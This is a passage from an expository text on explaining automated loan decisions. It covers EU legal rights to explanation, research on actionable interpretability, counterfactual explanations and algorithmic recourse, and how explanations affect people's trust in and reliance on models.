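According to the judgment, the main purpose of the right in such cases is to let people contest decisions. People cannot effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Yet the Court also allowed the Austrian court to accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is usually better suited to improving one's position than to contesting a decision. If the refusal relied on an outdated debt figure, the applicant would need more than a counterfactual to contest it. Article 15 separately gives her access to the data themselves, which would show the debt of 12,000, so the two rights together could help her both contest the refusal and improve her position.

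Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny customers access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

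The word "solely" limits this protection. If a loan officer reviews the score and makes a genuine decision, the lender may argue that Article 22 does not apply. The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers more of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision.

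It is uncertain whether she can already do so. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

It is unclear whether this delay extends to Article 86. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Omnibus postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system, not the Act's general starting date. The Commission's original proposal, as described in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, applied the delay to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that the right has applied since August. But the right covers only high-risk systems,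 and a lender could argue that a system does not legally count as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Until a court or an official text settles this, an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

| Rule | Reasons | Route to contest | Advice on what to change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, the principal ones | Not in the notice rules | No | In force, but related circulars withdrawn |
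| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, the procedure and principles applied | Yes | Not required, but may serve as the explanation | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the system's role and the main elements | Not in the right itself | No | Starting date disputed |

None of the three rules requires a lender to tell the applicant how to qualify next time. Only the GDPR combines an explanation with a right to contest the decision.

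### Whether research on models leads to action

Developers and professional users seldom need a legal right to see an explanation, but much research on explaining models does not tell them what to do. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible. They call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as safety or better performance. They define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made. If an engineer were already going to delete a set of mislabelled loan records, an attribution that pointed to them would not be actionable.

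Orgad and colleagues measure actionability on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a piece of research specifies the action. "Remove these 200 records and retrain the model" is more concrete than "this could make lending fairer." Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action works. The advice about the 200 records has no validation until somebody retrains the model without them and measures its errors.

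Some research does well on both scales. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study that used influence functions to find training demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. The robot achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Other proposals are concrete but untested. Still other work recommends no action at first. A 2021 analysis described parts of a language model as a memory of keys and values, and researchers later used that idea to edit what models had learned without retraining them.

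As evidence that the field has a problem, the paper cites a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The figure could be too high because one reviewer's opinion was enough for a paper to count. But the share could well be higher elsewhere, because these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on this subject. The paper also cites a study of citations, which found that interpretability papers mostly influence how other researchers think. Most citations do not credit them with changing a model's training, design or evaluation.

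A more serious challenge concerns steering, which means pushing a language model's outputs in a desired direction. Researchers can steer a model by using what they have learned about its internal features to change its activations while it runs. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting (writing better instructions) and fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples) often work better on AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025. An engineer can do either without understanding the model's internals.

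So developers who only want a model to behave differently may not need an explanation. The result is less informative about diagnosis. A hospital may want to know whether a model relies too heavily on patients' demographic data, and a better prompt would not answer that. Still, Orgad and colleagues accept that interpretability researchers should stop comparing their methods only with one another. If a method is supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, they want its inventors to compare it with careful prompting and light fine-tuning.

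They also want researchers to name their audience. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a map of pixels does not show this. A developer cannot do much with the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". The paper's list of audiences includes developers, engineers, experts, end users, policymakers and auditors, but not people in the loan applicant's position. It leaves them mainly to actionable explainability, a neighbouring field that studies what a person must change to get a different outcome.

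David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, objects that nobody can yet know which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that the field should keep track of what its findings make possible, but that they do not expect every paper to be immediately actionable. This standard is reasonable for the field as a whole but harder to apply to a single paper. The analysis of keys and values would have scored low on both scales in 2021, and a reviewer who relied on those scales might have rejected it.

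Others argue that only actions that improve safety matter, and that helping to improve models' performance could do harm. The paper favours a broader aim that includes both, which does not really answer the worry about harm. It responds more candidly to sceptics who doubt that interpretability can beat simpler methods, conceding that many lines of research lack decisive evidence and that the success stories it cites are a small fraction of the literature. It argues for patience because the field is young and today's models are only a few years old.

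### How much an explanation can improve a decision

Validation requires a measure of success. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to value an explanation by how much it can improve decisions on a given task. Their method requires researchers to specify the possible actions, the unknown state of the world, the probability of each state and the utility of each action in each state.

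The main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she does not. Skipping it has a fixed utility ε between 0 and 1, so the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

Suppose that ε is 0.5 and 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, and has an average utility of 0.5. Suppose the patients' files then divide them into two groups of equal size, with a 70% risk in one and 10% in the other. The doctor orders biopsies only for the first group and averages (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, so the information is worth 0.1. If the risks were 45% and 35% instead, the doctor would order no biopsies. The files would still be informative, but the information would be worth nothing because it would not change any decision.

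In general, the value of a signal V is

R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here v is what the decision-maker sees, a is an action, s is the true state and u is the utility. E is the expected value, and R(∅) is the best result available to someone who sees nothing about the individual case.

Guo and colleagues then prove that a perfectly rational person who already has a case's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is calculated from them. The attributions of −20, −6 and −16 for the loan refusal add no information about the applicant beyond her file and score. Explanations can help only because real people do not extract everything from the data they have.

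This leads to three different values:

- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where X is the full set of features. It is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the data, and it is the same for every explanation method.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's decisions without the explanation do not already capture.
- The behavioral value is the actual difference in people's results with and without the explanation, preferably measured in a randomised experiment.

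A researcher can estimate the theoretic value before recruiting any participants. For the biopsy task, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays and set ε at 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was room for improvement. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case each conveyed much less than this on their own. Rules applied to radiology reports stood in for doctors' decisions, so the example does not show how doctors would use the explanations.

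The method can also help to interpret finished experiments. In one that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people were poor at recognising deceptive hotel reviews without help. LIME's highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar examples raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. In experiments where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the effects of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. People could already judge these reviews well, and the explanations gave them little new information.

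Guo and colleagues also tested a task for developers and auditors. They trained two language models, one of them on data that included toxic comments, and measured whether explanations helped another language model, standing in for human auditors, tell which was which. The explanations listed up to five internal features found by a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained almost all the useful information, but they raised accuracy by only 2 points, while five raised it by 4. Human auditors might have made better or worse use of the same list.

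All these calculations need a utility function, and the parties may not share one. An explanation that helps an applicant overturn a wrong refusal is valuable to her, but the lender might count the time spent on her appeal as a loss.

### Reasons that people cannot use

One can also describe contesting a refusal as a decision, in which the applicant chooses whether to appeal without knowing whether the lender made a mistake. But suppose she no longer wants the loan, does not plan to apply for another and cannot appeal. An explanation could not improve any of her decisions, so by the decision-theoretic measure it is worth nothing to her. Many people would still think the lender owes her one, because it judged her and she has a claim to know on what grounds.

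Regulation B partly fits this view. A lender must disclose the actual reason for its decision, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan or can do nothing about it. The Court of Justice, by contrast, justified the right to an explanation mainly on the ground that it helps people contest decisions.

A defender of the decision-theoretic view could answer that reasons an applicant cannot use are still useful to others. Lenders may avoid deciding on grounds they would be embarrassed to put in a letter, and regulators can collect the letters and look for patterns. This accounts for many cases where people seem to be owed reasons they cannot use, but it does not explain why a lender should be truthful with an applicant if nobody else will ever read the letter.

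The objection does not apply to using the measure for a loan officer or a doctor, who consult explanations to make good decisions. By that standard, even the random highlights in the hotel experiment had some value, since people made fewer mistakes with them. But a lender that gave an applicant randomly chosen reasons would be deceiving her, even if its letter happened to lead her to pay off her debt and get the next loan.

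## How to work out what a refused applicant could change

A lender can run its model on altered versions of a refused application until it finds one that succeeds. It can then tell the applicant, for example, that she would have got the loan with 4,000 less debt, even if it does not understand the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such counterfactual explanations to give people reasons for automated decisions without disclosing how the model works. Researchers who study recourse also examine which changes a person could actually make.

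### Finding the nearest successful application

Wachter and colleagues want a counterfactual to change a person's real values as little as possible and to leave every feature it does not mention as it was. To find one, the developer looks for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises moving away from the real application. The developer starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

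Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose it is 8,000 for income, 3,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. The loan applicant's score would rise from 28 to 40 if she earned 6,000 more, paid off 4,000 of debt, or stayed three more years in the job. The distances for these changes are 0.75, 1.33 and 1.5, so the search changes her income. With λ at 0.01, it stops at an income of about 34,400 and a score of 36.9. With λ at 1, it reaches a score of 39.97.

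If debts varied twice as much among the lender's customers, paying off 4,000 would have a distance of only 0.67, and the letter would mention debt instead, even though neither the applicant nor the formula had changed.

The result also depends on the type of distance used. Adding up absolute differences tends to pick out a successful application that differs in only a few features. If the lender added up squared differences instead, without adjusting for spread, the nearest successful application would have about 830 more income, 1,240 less debt and 20 more months in the job. This answer is also correct, but it is harder to explain and gives the applicant three things to do.

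Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. Without adjusting for spread, the search produced impossible results, including a previous grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7. With the distance above, and with race limited to the two values in the data, the answers became readable. One Black student would have needed to be white and have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28. None of the white students' counterfactuals changed their race.

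No student can act on a counterfactual that changes their race, but it is strong evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways in which the output depends on the input.

### The cheapest change a person could make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that she can act on. For an applicant with features x, they look for the action a that solves

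min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x. It excludes any change to her age, allows her to gain a doctorate but not to lose one, and requires the number of credit cards to be whole. Ustun and colleagues divide each feature's possible values into steps and pass the problem to standard optimisation software. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action that would reverse the refusal or prove that there was none. The proof matters because an ordinary search can find nothing even when such an action exists.

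Suppose that within a year the loan applicant can raise her income by at most 2,000, add one year in her job, and pay off up to 5,000 of debt. The extra income and the extra year are worth 4 points each, and she needs 12. Every successful plan therefore includes paying off debt, although debt had the smallest Shapley value of the three features when the lender compared her with the reference applicant.

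| Plan | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off 4,000 now | 40 | Loan |
| Stay another year and pay off 2,667 | 40 | Loan |
| Stay another year, earn 2,000 more and pay off 1,334 | 40 | Loan |
| Stay another year, earn 2,000 more and pay off nothing | 36 | Refusal |

If she could pay off only 1,000, her highest possible score within the year would be 39, so she would have no recourse in that time.

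The lowest-cost plan depends on the cost function. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population, so that a change in income can be compared with a change in years of employment. To audit a model, they define a plan's cost as the largest percentile change it requires in any feature. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that every successful plan moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. To advise individuals, they use a logarithmic measure, so that the same percentile change has a higher cost for someone who starts at a higher percentile. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people with higher incomes and has a cost of 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th has a cost of only 0.11.

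Audits by Ustun and colleagues show that ordinary decisions in building a model can take recourse away. They trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers and varied how strongly the training procedure pushed weights towards zero. This had little effect on accuracy, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse entirely. The reason was a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. They suggest recording whether the customer has defaulted recently instead.

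Another audit compared two models, one trained on a full set of borrowers and the other on the same set without anyone under 35. Both models approved the same share of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A lender with few young customers in its records could therefore unintentionally make loans much harder for young people to get.

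### Changes that bring other changes with them

The plans in the table assume that the applicant gets her raise from her current employer. Suppose instead that she reads "with 6,000 more income, you would have got the loan" and finds a new job that pays 6,000 more. Her time in the current job falls to zero, and her score is 72 − 36 + 0 = 36. The lender refuses her again, although its letter correctly described the formula. She would have needed a new job that paid 8,000 more, or a year in the job that paid 6,000 more.

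In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) credit Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan with observing that a new job can change both income and length of employment. They argue that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Their method searches over actions and calculates how each would affect the other features. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others and on a remainder specific to the person.

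In their main example, someone earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. A lender grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance is at least $225,000. The nearest counterfactual is $5,000 more in the bank. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so the effect of a raise takes three steps to work out:

1. Find the personal remainder. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so this person has $2,500 more than the equation predicts.
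2. Set the salary to its new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 30% of $85,000 plus the remainder of $2,500 is $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. A method that ignored the raise's effect on savings would have given $25,000 as the required raise. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of the feature, and by that measure the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as saving $5,000 directly.

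They prove that advice taken straight from a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the features a person changes do not affect any others. They also distinguish features that people can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. For example, a credit score may rise when somebody saves more, but nobody can raise it directly.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data, for 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks. Advice based on counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the other kind for one type of model, and 65% more for another. A 32-year-old man who followed it would have had to wait six years, while the newer method would have let him apply after one year for $800 less.

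These savings depend on the causal equations being right. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which, then estimated the strength of the effects from past records, where a correlation may have other causes. Wachter and colleagues left causes out of their method partly because accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. That use doesn't require a causal model, since a mistyped debt figure has no effect on anyone's income. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but an applicant deciding whether to change jobs needs to know how that would affect her time in the job.

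### Naming only the features that would help

Lenders in the United States usually send refused applicants a short list of reasons instead of a plan. According to Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, they typically choose the reasons with attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. The paper proposes choosing them by responsiveness:

responsiveness of feature j = share of the possible changes to feature j that lead to approval

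A change to one feature includes any changes it causes in others. Within the same limits for the coming year, the loan applicant could reduce her debt by up to 5,000, which gives five possible reductions in steps of 1,000. Reductions of 4,000 and 5,000 would get her the loan, so debt has a responsiveness of 2/5. No possible change in income or time in the job is enough alone, so both have a responsiveness of 0. A letter based on these scores would name only debt, whereas one that ranked features by Shapley value would put income first.

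Cheon and colleagues tested how often attribution methods identify a feature that would help if changed. They used three public lending datasets, divided the features into steps so that they could check every possible change, and listed the four highest-scoring features for each refused person. The table gives the results for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the loan formula does. All figures are shares of the people refused.

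| Dataset | Could succeed by changing one feature | LIME named such a feature | SHAP named such a feature | SHAP did so when limited to changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's therefore contained nothing that would have changed the outcome. These figures make the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because 59% of the people refused could not have succeeded by changing any single feature. Among those who could, SHAP listed a useful feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than one in five. On the German data, SHAP listed no useful feature for anyone. Removing age and other fixed features from the lists helped, but many lists still contained nothing useful.

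These results show that a lender should not choose the reasons it gives by attribution alone if it wants them to help people qualify. They do not show that SHAP's attributions are wrong, because SHAP is not designed to find features that help people qualify.

Responsiveness gives every possible change the same weight, although paying off 5,000 is harder than paying off 1,000. It also considers only one feature at a time. If the applicant could pay off at most 3,000, all three features would have a responsiveness of 0, even though she would succeed if she stayed another year and paid off 2,667. Cheon and colleagues recommend a separate warning for people who need to change several features together.

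They suggest that lenders withhold the explanation from applicants who can do nothing to get approved, and notify developers or regulators. On the FICO data, this would affect 22.2% of those refused by the logistic regression and 53.1% of those refused by XGBoost, the opaque model. Withholding reasons would conflict with the American rules on refusal letters, and these applicants may still want to contest the decision. It seems better to tell them that nothing they can change would help.

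Even a responsive feature can mislead if the letter doesn't say in which direction and how far to change it. Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on the Give Me Some Credit data without dividing the features into steps. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, refused her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have got her the loan was a drop of at least 581. At most 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME contained even one feature that a person could keep moving in the direction she would expect.

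### Limits that the lender does not know about

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that counterfactual explanations rest on hidden assumptions. A lender can rule out changes in age for every applicant, but it doesn't know that one applicant cares for a parent and cannot work longer hours, or that another has no savings to pay off debt.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, measured how much such personal limits matter. They used artificial loan records, generated from equations that imitate the German credit data, in which people could change up to four features: income, savings, and the loan's amount and duration. They then restricted each simulated person to a random selection of these features and compared two methods. One searched through the possible changes and accepted only those that made the person's new profile at least as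 likely in the data as the old one. The other used a trained neural network that favoured plausible profiles but did not require them.

| Features each person could change | Search: people with advice that works | Network: people with advice that works | Network: people with a plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
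| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The network seems to help many more people, but when only one feature can change, about three quarters of the profiles its advice leads to are less likely than the ones people started with. An applicant told to double her income, for example, may not be able to do so, even if it would change the decision.

In the search, the average size of the change that working advice required rose only slightly, from 0.057 with four changeable features to 0.077 with one, because the average leaves out everyone who got no working advice. A lender that reported only this average would hide the people whom the limits affect most.

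Budde and colleagues recommend asking people beforehand what they cannot change and how hard the rest would be, for example by having them rank the features. They see little reason for people to lie, since false answers would only get them advice they cannot use. But asking does not give applicants new ways to get approved, and it may reveal that some have none. The paper simulated people's limits, so its percentages show how quickly recourse can disappear but do not measure how many real borrowers lack it.

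### Several routes to the same score

An applicant can often reach the threshold in several ways, and a lender that mentions only one makes the choice for her. Wachter and colleagues therefore favour giving people a varied set of counterfactuals. Repeating the search from different random starting points often produces such a set, because different runs can end at different solutions.

Ustun and colleagues build the set with a program that finds the easiest successful action, excludes that combination of features, and searches again until it has enough options or none remain. They call the list a flipset and suggest including it in refusal letters. For the loan applicant, the flipset could contain the plan to pay off 4,000 and the two plans that combine a smaller payment with another year in the job.

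Long lists of counterfactuals are harder to read. Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, had a language model turn sets of up to five counterfactuals into plain advice. Their example is a married man whom a classifier expected to earn less than $50,000 a year. Because they allowed every feature to vary, one counterfactual made him divorced and another made him a woman. The language model's output listed divorce among the main reasons, but later noted that divorcing was not a practical recommendation. It left out his sex, the reason an auditor would most want to know about. Fredes and Vitrià did not test the advice on people.

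### Advice that expires

All these methods calculate advice for the model that made the decision. Suppose the applicant pays off 4,000, as the lender's letter advised, but by the time she reapplies, the lender has retrained its model on newer data and raised the threshold to 42. She scores 40, so the lender refuses her again.

A safety margin would have helped. If the lender had told her to pay off 5,000, she would have scored 43. Each extra point costs her 333 in repayments, and nobody knows in advance how many points she will need under the next model. The lender could take on the risk instead, by promising to judge her next application by the old formula for a stated period. It would then sometimes have to approve people whom its newer model rates as too risky.

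Her own circumstances can change as well. If she pays off 4,000 but also changes jobs, her score is again only 36. Ustun and colleagues warn that people may undo good advice by changing a feature the letter doesn't mention. They suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or adding a margin. For this problem, Cheon and colleagues offer a stricter version of their score, which counts how often a change would succeed under the least favourable small shifts in the other features.

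The letter could also give ranges, for example by telling the applicant that she will qualify if her debt is at most 7,000, her income is at least 30,000 and she has been in her job for at least a year. Anyone within all three ranges scores at least 43. With ranges, she can see the conditions and has some freedom in how to meet them, but meeting them guarantees her a margin of only 3 points if the model changes.

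### Becoming a better borrower or only looking like one

Some changes raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. If she borrows 4,000 from a relative and uses it to pay off her recorded debt, her score rises to 40 although she owes as much as before. In the German credit data, the recommended changes for a woman in one of Ustun and colleagues' flipsets are to borrow much less, repay sooner and get a telephone. Borrowing less would make the loan easier to repay, but getting a telephone probably wouldn't.

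Lenders may also worry that detailed advice reveals their model, and in the loan example it does. An applicant who is told that 6,000 more income, 4,000 less debt or three more years would each be enough can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4. Ustun and colleagues mention an attempt in Germany to reconstruct the Schufa credit score from data that the public contributed. They propose calculating how many pieces of advice somebody would need to reconstruct a model, so that the lender can judge the risk.

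A lender could make its model harder to game by using features that applicants can't change, such as age or an old default, but this may leave some applicants without recourse. A linear model that uses only changeable features, and doesn't give everyone the same decision, offers every applicant a way to get approved, including those who want to game it.

Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the incentive to game a lending model. The lender calculates how hard it would be for a refused applicant to get approved, first by changing only features that affect their ability to repay, such as income, and then by also changing easily manipulated ones, such as social media presence. If approval is much easier in the second case, applicants have an incentive to manipulate the model, and the lender can remove the features responsible. To do this, the lender must know which features affect repayment,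 but records of past loans mainly show which ones correlate with it.

Gaming the model does not always harm the lender. If the model underrates an applicant who would have repaid, a cosmetic change corrects the mistake. But the lender cannot tell these applicants apart from the rest. If many applicants buy telephones to qualify, owning one will stop predicting repayment. The lender will then retrain its model, and the advice will no longer work.

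### From calculated advice to people who follow it

Ustun, Karimi, Cheon, Budde and their colleagues measured recourse by running models on existing or simulated records. A figure such as 95.9% is the share of people for whom the advice would work if they followed it exactly. It does not measure how many would try, how many would manage it, or how many would then repay their loans.

Only 7% of papers that proposed a method for generating counterfactuals included any evaluation with users, according to a 2023 count cited by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. In their own experiment, 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model's prediction. Some also saw a single counterfactual, some saw ranges of values, and some saw no explanation. Those who saw ranges made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, but the benefit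 of a single counterfactual was not statistically significant. Neither kind of explanation helped participants predict the model's estimates for new houses.

These participants were judging houses and did not have to change anything about their own lives. To find out whether recourse helps refused applicants, a lender would have to choose some at random to receive advice and send the rest ordinary refusal letters, then record who reapplied, who got a loan and who repaid it.

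## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Recourse concerns what an applicant can do after a refusal, but the loan officer must first decide whether to follow the model. Explanations are supposed to give the officer the right amount of trust in it. Researchers study this by asking people how much they trust a system or by recording how often they follow its advice. The two measures can differ because people sometimes follow systems they do not trust.

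### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. They define it as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable, meaning that she has something to lose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues conclude in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that trust requires risk. A loan officer can trust a credit score in this sense because a wrong score might lead to a default. Someone who already knows the answer to a trivial question does not depend on the model, so asking whether she trusts it measures very little.

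Reliance is the behaviour of following advice, which researchers can observe directly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bank adviser to show how reliance differs from trust. A client may distrust the adviser and still decide that following the advice is her best option. She may also trust the adviser in general but think a particular piece of advice is wrong.

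Trust and reliance differ most when people have no choice. If a lender forbids its officers to override the score, an officer who thinks the model is useless will still follow it every time. A questionnaire would find low trust even though the lender's records showed complete reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

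Trust still makes reliance more likely. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But trust predicts reliance only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, answers to a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with following the advice, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance.

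Some researchers nevertheless call reliance "demonstrated trust", and others use "appropriate trust" to mean following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. When a study claims that explanations increased trust, readers therefore have to check whether participants reported more trust or made different decisions.

### Warranted trust

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whereas trust is an attitude of the person using it. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning something specific that people expect of it, if it can meet that expectation. A lending model might be trustworthy for predicting repayment but not for treating men and women equally.

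Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In that case, making the model worse would reduce the trust. Suppose an officer trusts the lender's model because the software looks professional. Companies with large budgets tend to buy both good software design and good models, so the model may be excellent. But if the lender replaced the model with a worse one and kept the same interface, the officer would trust it just as much. His trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails, because he is right about it only by luck.

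Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from a model's record. It is warranted only if the cases in the record resemble the ones to come, so a good record with older borrowers is weak evidence of how the model will do with applicants in their twenties. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. It is warranted only if the user understands how the model really reached its output and that reasoning matches her own idea of good reasoning for the task. So someone who knows nothing about lending could follow every step of the loan formula and still have no reason to trust it.

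Explanations mainly matter for intrinsic trust. A loan officer who has compared the model's scores with the outcomes of hundreds of loans can have warranted trust in the model without seeing an explanation.

### Two ratios for measuring reliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, in which people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this is possible only if the system's errors have some pattern. If the errors are random, people do best to always follow a system that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. Judging each case separately is worthwhile if, for example, the system tends to underrate people who have recently changed jobs.

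Counting how often people accept right advice also has a flaw. When the officer and the model agree, nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the model or on himself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people make a first judgement, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

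relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept / cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

A person who always switched to the model's answer when the model was right, and always kept their own when the model was wrong, would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues expect this to remain a theoretical goal.

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 100 old loans and already knows which borrowers repaid. Some officers see only the model's advice, and others also see an explanation. For simplicity, assume that officers never change their minds when the model agrees with them.

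| First judgement and advice | Loans | Right final decisions without explanations | Right final decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Only the officer right | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 69 |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and relative self-reliance falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Officers follow the model in 33 of the 50 disagreements instead of 21. They correct six more of their own mistakes but also adopt six more of the model's, so accuracy stays at 69%.

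The explanations had a large effect on how often officers followed the model, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that they had no effect. Measuring only how often officers followed the model would not show whether the effect was good or bad. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against using either measure alone, since an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people follow a good model more often.

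*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. Without explanations, the officers followed the model in 21 disagreements and got 69 of the 100 loans right, 4.8 more than the average if those 21 had been chosen at random (64.2). With explanations, they followed it in 33 and again got 69 right, but this was only 2.4 more than the random average (66.6). The explanations made the officers worse at spotting the model's mistakes. Accuracy did not fall, because the model was right in 30 of the 50 disagreements and following it more often offset the officers' poorer choices.

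Schemmer and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no definition, under which people rely appropriately if they do better with the advice than either they or the system would alone. The officers alone would get 60 loans right and the model alone 70, so neither group meets this standard. An officer who followed the model blindly would get 70 right, slightly more than either group.

Real experiments can produce the same pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

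The ratios require a first judgement, which many workplaces never record. An officer usually opens a file with the score already on it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking for a first judgement may change the result, because people tend to stick to what they first said.

### The argument that explanations build appropriate trust

The claim that explanations lead to appropriate trust depends on four premises:

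1. The explanation shows the model's actual reasons.
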